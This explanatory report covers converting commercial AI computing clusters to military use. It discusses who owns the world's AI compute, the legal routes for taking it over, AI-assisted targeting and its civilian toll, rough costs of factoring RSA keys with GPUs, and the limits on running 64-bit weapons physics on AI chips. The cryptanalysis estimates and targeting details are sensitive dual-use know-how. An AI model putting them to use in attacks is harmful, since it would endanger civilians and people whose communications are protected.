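# Turning AI computing clusters to wartime use: what could be converted, and what limits it

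## What an AI cluster is, who owns it, and what wartime use would require

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised computer chips, joined by fast links so that they can work on one large calculation or many smaller ones. Companies build clusters to make and run artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots and coding assistants. In 2019 the largest clusters were in government laboratories, which used them for science. Private companies, mostly American, now own most of the largest clusters, which are industrial facilities that use as much electricity as a city.

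Armed forces can use the same machines to sift intelligence, run their own AI models and simulate weapons, and in a war they would want to do more of this at short notice. Repurposing means moving existing civilian computing capacity ("compute") to military work by contract, by government order or by physically rebuilding the site. The natural comparison is with the car factories that switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what the machines are and who controls them now.

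### Chips, clusters and rented time

The basic part of an AI cluster is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very fast, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are different designs for the same purpose, and "GPU" here covers them too unless the difference matters. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven.

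These chips get much of their speed from using fewer bits for each number. AI tolerates the lost precision, and halving the bits roughly doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second, so the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Much physics simulation, however, needs 64 bits.

AI clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model by processing a huge body of text or images for weeks or months and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or read a photograph. Companies put training sites where they can find enough power and tend to put inference closer to customers, as IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) noted in early 2025. The type of work also affects how easily chips can be borrowed. Inference breaks into many small, separate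 jobs, so a tenth of the chips can produce about a tenth of the answers. A large training run uses thousands of chips together on one job, and removing some of them generally means stopping the run and restarting it on fewer.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business that SpaceX gained when it bought the developer xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has at least 440,000 Nvidia chips, 946 megawatts of power for the computing equipment, and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40% to the power needed for computing, so the whole site may need between 1.1 and 1.3 gigawatts at its peak. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Land clearing began in February 2025, the first 110,000 chips were running by October, and the site reached its present size in June 2026. To get power quickly,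 the company installed gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. All these figures for the site are estimates from satellite pictures, cooling equipment and company filings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about four in five power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Besides SpaceXAI, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also run work there. This is cloud rental: a customer pays for time on someone else's machines and uses them over a network, while the owner keeps the hardware, employs the staff and pays for the electricity. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the price of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month. Renting is normal among leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware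 they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A defence ministry that rented a cluster would be using the same arrangement.

### Who holds the world's AI compute

Counting chips is misleading because some are many times faster than others. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Colossus 2 comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has more power (1,037 megawatts) but less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents), according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), so which cluster is the world's largest depends on the measure. Because the unit covers only 8-bit arithmetic, a site's total is a poor guide to how well it would simulate an explosion.

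Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. That implies a world stock of about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would bring the Chinese share to 8 or 9%.

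Shares of compute by location differ slightly from shares by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share at less than 5% and finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less compute than New Carlisle. The closeness of the 71% and 72% figures is a coincidence. American companies own clusters abroad, where foreign law also applies, and Chinese companies rent compute outside China that a war could suddenly cut off.

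Individual sites differ even more than national totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. It has 7% of Colossus 2's compute and 18% of its power, so the American site gets about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt. A Chinese planner who wanted to match Colossus 2 with Huawei's current chips would need more electricity as well as more chips.

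How much do governments own? The best long series comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who assembled data on 500 large systems built between 2019 and early 2025. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 chips and a cost of about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a cost of about $7 billion. Over those years the private share of total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, and the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Governments announce their machines more readily than companies do, however, so Pilz and colleagues think the real shift may be larger still. (The same data put 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China, an older and rougher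 estimate than the customs figures.)

Epoch AI's more recent ownership data doesn't list governments separately, and no public count will include clusters that intelligence agencies keep secret. The systems the US government has announced are small by commercial standards. The largest at the Energy Department's laboratories will be Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. That is less than a quarter of the number of chips at Colossus 2. If the US government suddenly needed a very large amount of AI compute, it would have to get most of it from companies.

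Those companies do not keep computing capacity in reserve. IFP calculated that building a data center for H100s cost about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity cost only about 5% of that. Switching a chip off therefore saves very little, and operators aim to run close to full capacity around the clock. A new military user would mostly displace existing users, which might include an AI developer in the middle of a training run or Google's or Meta's advertising business, which uses a great deal of compute to choose what people see. Interrupting the advertising business for a few months would hurt shareholders more than the war effort, so a sensible planner would consider taking that capacity early. But Meta had no cloud division as of early 2026, so much of that capacity has never been available to rent.

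Building new clusters will not help much in a short war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, though Colossus 2 went from cleared land to its first working cluster in eight. The stock of AI chips is growing very quickly, however. The compute in newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Epoch AI estimates that the world total tripled in 2025. Any inventory a planner draws up is therefore badly out of date within a year. This growth depends on factories in Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips and where a war might well start.

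### Four things "repurposing" can mean

Turning an AI cluster to wartime use can mean any of several actions, which differ in how the law treats them, how long they take and what the military ends up with. Colossus 2 can illustrate all of them.

The mildest option is to buy computing time. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, signs a contract and becomes another tenant alongside Anthropic and Cursor. SpaceXAI keeps running the site, and the building stays the same. If there is free capacity, work can start as soon as the accounts and software are ready, but there usually isn't much.

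Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the US government can avoid a wait by requiring a supplier to fill its order before other customers' orders. The military still pays and still gets an ordinary share of a commercial cluster, but other customers may have to wait longer.

Directing what the cluster runs is a larger step, because the state then chooses the work. It might order SpaceXAI to run a particular model for the armed forces, stop a training run, or hold the entire site at the government's disposal. An owner can plan around a very demanding customer, but loses control of the cluster when the state directs its use. Others may also have a claim on it. Epoch AI points out that outside investors own parts of some AI data centers and that lenders hold others as collateral, so an order would affect those contracts too.

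Physical conversion makes the cluster secure enough to hold secret files. Technicians cut its links to the internet, guards control the building, staff with security clearances take over maintenance, and officials inspect the cluster before authorising it. This is the slowest of the four kinds of conversion and the hardest to undo, since drives that have held secret files cannot simply go back to paying customers.

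These four are separate matters, not successive stages. For example, a company might convert a building under a voluntary, profitable contract, and a government might seize control of a cluster without ever putting anything secret on it.

Clusters need conversion because governments classify information according to the harm its release would do. In the United States most government information is unclassified, though some of that is still sensitive. Officials mark information secret if its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave (a lower grade, confidential, also exists). Agencies keep separate networks for different levels, because any open connection between them gives a spy or a careless employee a way to carry secrets out. Networks for secret data and above are generally air-gapped, meaning physically separated from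 the public internet. A computer that processes secret files must be protected at the secret level, as must its backups, and the people who repair it must be cleared to that level. These requirements are hard to meet in a commercial cloud, where many customers share machines and reach them over the internet.

### The planner's questions, in order

Anyone deciding whether a cluster is worth having in a war can save effort by asking questions in the right order, since an early "no" makes the rest irrelevant.

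1. Does the job suit the chips? Running a language model over intercepted messages is what the hardware is for. A physics code that needs 64-bit numbers may run poorly on it, or may need months of rewriting.

2. Can the state obtain them? The answer depends on who owns the chips, who already has a contract for them, which country they stand in and what the law allows. It also depends on whether the owner cooperates, because the company's engineers know how to keep the thing running and the government's mostly don't.

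3. May the data go there? A cluster can be ideal for a task and legally available, and still be useless for it if the inputs are secret and the building is not cleared. Sometimes the planner can split the task so that only unclassified parts leave the secure network.

4. Can the site survive? Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, a study of compute as an instrument of national power, cite Iran's targeting of data centers with drones. A gigawatt site is also impossible to hide. Analysts at Epoch AI judged that buildings at Horinger were operating partly from signs of moving cooling fans in satellite pictures, and a hostile air force can presumably do better. Breaking the power supply or the cooling would stop the chips without touching them.

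5. Does the result matter in the war? This is the easiest question to skip. The model that Clancy and Naugle build assumes that a nation's total computing capacity determines its national power in AI. That may be a reasonable simplification for long-run competition between states, but a planner with a war on cannot take it for granted. If an army is short of shells, finding twice as many targets does not help it much. A training run that takes four months is no use to a campaign that ends in two.

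## Military jobs that run on AI clusters

Armed forces already use AI models that run on the same chips as commercial chatbots. Most of this work is inference, so it can use whatever part of a cluster is free. A few jobs could fill a site like Colossus 2, but drawing up target lists, which gets most of the press coverage, probably needs very little compute.

### Sifting intercepts and imagery

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can review. An AI system condenses recorded calls, text messages, satellite pictures and drone video into much shorter outputs, such as a translated transcript, a picture with a box around a suspected missile launcher, or a note that two phones keep turning up in the same place. An analyst then checks what the system flags.

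Searching recordings and pictures suits AI chips very well, because a chip can process each one separately. One server can search the footage from a few drones. An agency that wants to search everything it collects, and to search the archive again whenever a better model comes out, could use about as much compute as it can buy.

American officials say that AI is particularly valuable for finding intercepted messages that analysts had overlooked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026. The same officials said that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those networks lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for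 chips, which Congress still had to approve, and began moving $800 million from other budgets to buy some sooner. Agencies that will pay this much presumably find the tools useful, but nobody has published how many missed messages AI has found or how many of them mattered.

### Proposing targets: Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI system for targeting and battlefield management. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage. Google was the first contractor but left after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir now does most of the work. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces to produce a ranked list of possible targets, with coordinates and options for which aircraft or weapon could hit each one. After a strike,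 it helps assess the damage.

The Pentagon began connecting a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to Maven in late 2024 so that users could ask questions in ordinary English. More than 20,000 military staff were using the system by May 2025. The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reports these details in *ইরানে মার্কিন হামলার কেন্দ্রীয় ভূমিকায় এআই, ব্যবহৃত হচ্ছে যেভাবে*, citing the Washington Post. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

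The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was the first large war in which the United States used all this. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is about 430 a day, which fits the 300 to 500 a day that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted after the third week. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites two unnamed people, quoted by the Washington Post, who said Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets while commanders were preparing the attack. One of them said the pairing had turned weeks of planning into something close to real time.

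The Pentagon was already phasing out Claude by then, because it had fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of use. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said in June that the military had also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, spoke in March of "a variety of advanced AI tools".

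The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the Pentagon has not explained precisely how AI found targets in Iran, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed. Outsiders therefore don't know how many of the 13,000 targets came from the software rather than from human analysts, what share of the software's suggestions were wrong, or how many chips it ran on.

There is good evidence that the military used AI heavily, but very little about whether it helped. The number of targets struck measures activity, and it also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and on the fact that two air forces were flying. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign planned without Maven. The best argument for a benefit concerns the opening days, when a defender can still move launchers and hit back. Ajker Patrika reports that one of the Post's anonymous sources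 said the faster tempo had reduced Iran's ability to retaliate. That is plausible, but it is one person's judgement.

Results in the later months were less encouraging. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. In late November Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He is surely right on the narrower question of compute, because listing targets faster adds almost nothing once a commander is short of worthwhile ones.

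On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. If an old database entry was the cause, more compute would only have produced the same error sooner. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI copying existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. He also thinks that a military that never checks the results afterwards cannot know whether its tools are helping.

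Checking proposed targets requires human analysts. If an analyst needs an hour to review each target properly, a thousand targets a day require more than a hundred analysts working eight-hour shifts. Doubling the number of GPUs without adding analysts would lead to longer queues or shorter reviews.

Heavy use creates dependence, whatever the benefit. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, recalled his alarm at the thought that the software might fail or refuse a request during a fight. A state can try something similar with only access to a commercial service, without a system like Maven or a cluster of its own. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

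### Planning, logistics and paperwork

A logistics system takes in stock levels, ship movements, fuel use and orders, and produces a schedule or a warning that a unit will run out of something. Much of the calculation is older than modern AI and runs well on ordinary processors. Language models mainly help with the text around it, since they can pull figures out of badly formatted reports, draft several versions of a plan, and summarise what changed overnight. One headquarters would need a few servers for this, but many more if its staff wanted to run each plan thousands of times against a simulated enemy.

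The military has used Maven to track supplies and summarise reports from the field, but most of the published figures are for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 and handles data up to Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for its most sensitive unclassified information. According to a Pentagon statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, entering tens of millions of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of agents (models that carry out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one). The Pentagon official Cameron Stanley said at an event that MeriTalk covered that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform by late September. Before the platform opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the department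 had used AI.

This is very fast adoption for a military bureaucracy, though most of the uses are less dramatic. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, described the department to DefenseScoop as "a world of paper" and expected AI to help fill in forms and format talking points. Stanley mentioned a pilot project to speed up defence contracts, which might matter a great deal in a long war. But the Pentagon's figures count users and prompts, so they don't show whether contracts are being signed any sooner.

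### Finding software flaws and training specialised models

An AI model that looks for software flaws takes in a program's code and lists its weak points, sometimes with a working demonstration that an attacker could use them. Defenders repair the flaws, while attackers keep them secret and use them to break in. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic's Mythos model is so good at finding flaws that the company at first shared it with only a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms. The White House let the NSA keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The NSA would not comment, so what it uses the model for is unknown.

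Searching one program for flaws may take only a few servers for some hours or days, but searching all the software that an army, its suppliers and its power companies rely on could occupy thousands of GPUs at once. The larger search would be easy to expand at short notice because each program is a separate job. Mythos runs more efficiently on Nvidia's newest chips but can use the previous generation, so older clusters would also be of some use. For defence, the limit is again people, because engineers must repair the flaws and users must install the repairs before anyone is protected.

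Engineers make a specialised model by training an existing one further on examples of what it must recognise, such as labelled pictures of camouflaged vehicles or recordings of a new jamming signal. The extra training might take one server a few hours for a small vision model, and perhaps a few hundred GPUs some days for a large language model. The result is a file that anyone can copy to other machines. Training a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands of GPUs for months, and a state already at war would rarely have a reason to start.

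David Deptula, a retired American general who runs an institute for air power, has warned that a shortfall in data storage and computing could be "catastrophic", partly because armies need compute to train AI on everything they collect. As Ma reports it, the warning includes no estimate of how much compute they need. The need for speed is easier to show. Ukrainian drone units may find that a technique that works on Monday has stopped working by Friday, according to Kaluderovic (2026), in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Such a unit needs a new model within days, though not a very large one.

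### Breaking old encryption

RSA is a widely used form of encryption that depends on a lopsided piece of arithmetic. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, and recovering them from the product ("factoring" it) is extremely hard. An attacker puts in a public key, which contains the product, and gets out the private key, which can unlock messages that the public key protected. The length of the product in bits sets the difficulty. From 2020 the public record for one of the standard challenge numbers stood at 829 bits, and that effort took several months and tens of thousands of computers, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

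The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026, both times on idle GPU machines. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3. The work took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu priced at around $414,000 (Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). That run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which implies about 1,100 GPUs on average. At its peak it used up to 2,048 (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"*). AI agents helped both men adapt existing software to GPUs. Neither used a new mathematical attack.

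Many websites and banks use 2,048-bit keys, which remain far out of reach. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that such a key is about 35 billion times harder than Weis's number. By that estimate, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would need about 50,000 years to break one key.

RSA keys of 1,024 bits are obsolete but survive in old equipment, and a spy agency may hold years of recorded traffic that they protected. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis as saying that these keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-center GPUs. The usual formula for how the difficulty grows is consistent with Weis's claim. It makes a 1,024-bit key about 30 times harder to factor than an 896-bit one, so the work would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or a little over a month on 10,000 GPUs. The true figure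 may be higher, because one stage of the work is hard to spread across many machines, or lower, because AI agents at Google DeepMind have found a cheaper way to factor keys of this size, as reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

Breaking a cryptographic key is one military job that calls for a borrowed cluster. It needs thousands of GPUs for weeks, the records show that it can use idle time, and the cluster is no longer needed once the key is broken. The value is uncertain, though. Each key is a separate job, so an agency would have to choose carefully which ones to attack. No government has said that it is doing this.

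New mathematics could weaken encryption sooner than new chips could. The NSA issued an advisory on December 2, 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic found advances in cryptography that they have not published. Government and industry urged everyone to move to newer encryption. As of early December, nobody had shown a working attack on the encryption systems in general use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

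### How many GPUs would it take?

The Pentagon has not said how much compute any of this uses, but a rough calculation is possible. Language models process text in tokens, each of which is about three-quarters of an English word. The number of GPUs needed is then:

GPUs = users × tokens per user per day ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per GPU × share of time in use)

If all 2 million weekly users of GenAI.mil used it every day, at 100,000 tokens each, they would use 200 billion tokens a day. A GPU that processes 2,000 tokens a second and is busy for half of the day's 86,400 seconds can process 86.4 million tokens a day. Serving all the users would therefore take about 2,300 GPUs, or roughly 0.5% of the chips at Colossus 2.

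Only the number of users comes from a source; the other inputs are assumptions. The least certain is the speed of 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, because speed varies enormously with the size of the model and the kind of chip. As a low reference point, the software newsletter TLDR (2026) reported a method that reached 292 tokens a second on one H100 handling a single request at a time. At that speed, the estimate rises to about 16,000 GPUs. Operators normally process many requests together, which raises the total speed several times over, so 2,000 is reasonable for a mid-sized model, though a very large model on older chips could be slower.

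The figure of 100,000 tokens per user per day is probably much too high for present use, since it amounts to a novel a day for each user. If the "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months meant 50 million, the 1.3 million users each entered one prompt about every four days on average. At a generous 5,000 tokens for each prompt and its answer, the whole platform would have kept about 20 GPUs busy, or three ordinary servers. The real number was surely higher, because agents may generate many tokens that the prompt count leaves out, and a service needs spare capacity for peak hours. Even so, office chat for an entire military takes little computing power by the standards of commercial AI.

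Targeting also seems to need little computing power. If a model processed a million tokens of reports for each proposed target, a thousand targets a day would occupy about 12 GPUs.

The total computing demand grows when AI agents work without waiting for a person. The Pentagon has around three million military and civilian staff, so the number of users cannot rise much further, but an agent can run all night. Video also takes a lot of computing, because a model that handles images turns each frame into hundreds of tokens. The table shows how much the total varies. Every row assumes that the GPUs are busy half the time.

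| Work | Assumptions | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat for 2 million people | 100,000 tokens each per day; 2,000 tokens a second per GPU | 2,300 |
| The same chat on slower hardware | 292 tokens a second per GPU | 16,000 |
| One always-on agent for each of 2 million people | 50 tokens a second per agent; 2,000 per GPU | 100,000 |
| 10,000 video feeds, one frame a second | 250 tokens per frame; 2,000 a second per GPU | 2,500 |
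| 10,000 video feeds, all 25 frames a second | The same | 62,500 |

The GPU count in the agent row equals that of the Energy Department's planned Solstice machine. The video rows are probably too high for routine watching, because a small, purpose-built detector can spot a moving truck with a tiny fraction of the computing, and the large model then needs to examine only what the detector flags. None of the totals account for the separation of secret and unclassified networks, each of which needs its own reserve of chips.

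The spy agencies' request for $9 billion suggests that they expect demand nearer the bottom of the table than the top. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, that money would buy about 110,000 GPUs, or somewhat fewer if the building had to be secure enough for classified work.

### Jobs that stay at the front

Some of the most important military uses of AI gain little from a distant cluster, however large. A drone steering itself into a target has to recognise it, follow it and adjust course many times a second. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about an eighth of a second to get from Virginia to the western Pacific and back, and real networks are slower. An interceptor closing at 100 metres a second travels more than 12 metres in that time. This delay rules out steering from a distant cluster, though it hardly matters to a planner waiting for a summary.

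The link may also fail. Kaluderovic reports that new Ukrainian interceptors use a cheap optical module to lock on to a Russian drone by sight, then switch off their own radio. After that, jamming cannot stop them. Vehicles also use an onboard chip to avoid obstacles and keep formation.

Bandwidth also limits how much video a unit can send to a data center. One high-definition feed takes about 10 megabits a second, and a Starlink satellite terminal can send only 10 to 30. A battalion with a hundred drones therefore cannot stream everything, even when nobody is jamming the signal. It has to process the video nearby and send short summaries.

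Kaluderovic proposes a layered arrangement. Clusters in allied countries would train models and look for patterns across a theatre of war. Protected data centers inside Ukraine would run regional command systems. Rugged servers with brigades and battalions would coordinate hundreds of drones. Each server would cost about $2 million, or $5 million with protection, power and cooling. The proposal opens with an invented story of a Ukrainian drone swarm that fails when it loses its connection to the cloud. But the limits on delay and bandwidth are real, and would apply equally to American forces far from home.

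A distant cluster can still help a drone before it takes off. Engineers at a large site could retrain the drone's model overnight to recognise a new kind of decoy, and the unit would need only a brief connection to download it. The model in a small drone may be a file of about 50 megabytes, which takes 40 seconds to download over a 10-megabit-per-second link.

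## Simulating weapons physics on chips built for AI

Most AI work needs only low-precision arithmetic, which is why the jobs described so far suit AI clusters. Simulating an explosion, the airflow around a missile or the strength of an alloy usually requires higher precision, and one recent generation of AI chips does high-precision arithmetic very slowly.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons laboratories use simulations, along with records of old tests and smaller experiments, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. A typical simulation divides space into millions of small cells. The program calculates how pressure, temperature and velocity change in each cell over a tiny step of time, then repeats the calculation for the next step, often many thousands of times.

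### Why physics codes use 64-bit numbers

A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value. The 64-bit format, FP64, keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about 7. Seven digits can be too few when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, because the matching leading digits cancel.

Suppose two neighbouring cells have pressures of 1,000,000.12 and 1,000,000.05. The difference, 0.07, pushes air from the first to the second. For numbers around a million, FP32 can store only multiples of 0.0625, so the computer rounds the pressures to 1,000,000.125 and 1,000,000.0625 and gets a difference of 0.0625. Each pressure is off by at most one part in 80 million, but the force on the air is off by 11%. FP64 would get the difference right to about eight digits.

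Small additions can also vanish. If a program keeps adding 1 to an FP32 total, the total stops growing at 16,777,216, because the format cannot hold the next whole number. The limit is 16 in one common 8-bit format and about 9 quadrillion in FP64. A simulation that adds a little heat to a cell at every step can lose energy in the same way.

Not every simulation needs FP64. The European weather centre, for example, makes its daily forecasts in FP32. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026), a survey by about 40 specialists, points out that FP64's main attraction is its wide margin for error, so programmers rarely have to think about rounding. Anyone who wants to run a weapons code with fewer digits first has to show that the answers are still good, which takes time.

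### The fall in FP64 speed

Engineers measure speed in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations a second. A million teraflops make an exaflop. Nvidia rates the H100 at 34 teraflops in FP64, or 67 on its matrix units, the circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers. The next-generation B200 reaches 40. Nvidia then redesigned the chip as the B300 to do more low-precision AI work, and it lost nearly all of its FP64 speed. Nvidia lists a rack of 72 B300s at 100 teraflops in FP64, about 1.4 per chip, and other published figures are nearer 1.3. The newest chip, Rubin, is back up to 33 teraflops in FP64, but its 8-bit arithmetic is about 500 times faster.

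| Chip | Native FP64, teraflops | 8-bit (FP8), teraflops | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Peak FP64 of 100,000 chips, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 (67 on matrix units) | 2,000 | 3.35 | 3.4 (6.7) |
| B200 | 40 | 5,000 | 8 | 4.0 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 3.3 |

"Native" means that the chip's own circuits do the FP64 arithmetic, without help from software. The last column can be compared with El Capitan, the weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *Highlights* (2026), from the supercomputer-ranking organisation TOP500, lists it at 1.809 exaflops on Linpack, a test that solves an enormous set of equations. On paper, 100,000 H100s are nearly twice as fast as El Capitan, and 100,000 B300s are about one-fourteenth as fast.

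That comparison favors the H100s because it sets their theoretical peak against El Capitan's measured score. Microsoft's Eagle, an H100 cluster in the company's Azure cloud, allows a fairer one. It scored 561.2 petaflops (0.56 exaflops) on Linpack, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). Eagle has 14,400 GPUs, so each delivered about 39 teraflops, partly from its matrix units. If that rate held for 100,000 H100s, they would reach 3.9 exaflops, about twice El Capitan's score.

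Totals in H100-equivalents don't show this difference, since a B200 and a B300 both count as about 2.5. If all 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 were B200s, its peak in FP64 would be about 18 exaflops. If they were all B300s, it would be 0.6 exaflops. A planner who wants to run physics simulations needs to know which chips a cluster has, and might do better with an older cluster than with the newest one.

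### Why peak speed overstates useful work

Linpack is an easy test because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. Many physics codes use each number they fetch only once or twice. A second test, HPCG, imitates those codes, and El Capitan reaches only 17.41 petaflops on it, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), or 1% of its Linpack score. Japan's Fugaku reaches 16 petaflops on HPCG with a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed.

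A simple rule gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular calculation:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

The loss of native FP64 most slows calculations that do a lot of arithmetic on each number. A basic step in an airflow code, which updates each cell from its six nearest neighbours, does only about half an operation for every byte fetched. An H100 can fetch 3.35 terabytes a second, so it runs this step at no more than 1.7 teraflops, or 5% of its peak. A B300 could fetch enough data for 4 teraflops, but its arithmetic circuits can do only 1.3. The B300 is therefore only about a fifth slower than the H100 on this step, although its peak is 26 times lower. A Rubin chip could reach 9.6 teraflops.

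The best public evidence on how many weapons codes are like that is in the National Academies' *Disruptions to the Computing Technology Ecosystem for Stockpile Stewardship* (2023), which includes measurements from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In five test cases, FP64 arithmetic made up between 2% and 26% of the operations. The rest was fetching data, looking up positions in tables and choosing between branches of the program. Two of Los Alamos's main codes ran about eight times faster on processors with faster memory, without any change to the software. Arithmetic speed seemed to limit only the code with the 26% share, which tracks radiation, so that code would probably lose the most speed on a B300.

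The speed of the links between chips is another limit. Neighbouring cells affect one another, so the chips must exchange results at every step, and some methods need an exchange across the whole machine. AI clusters have fast links because training needs them too. Even so, adding chips to a simulation of fixed size soon stops helping, because the chips spend a growing share of their time communicating.

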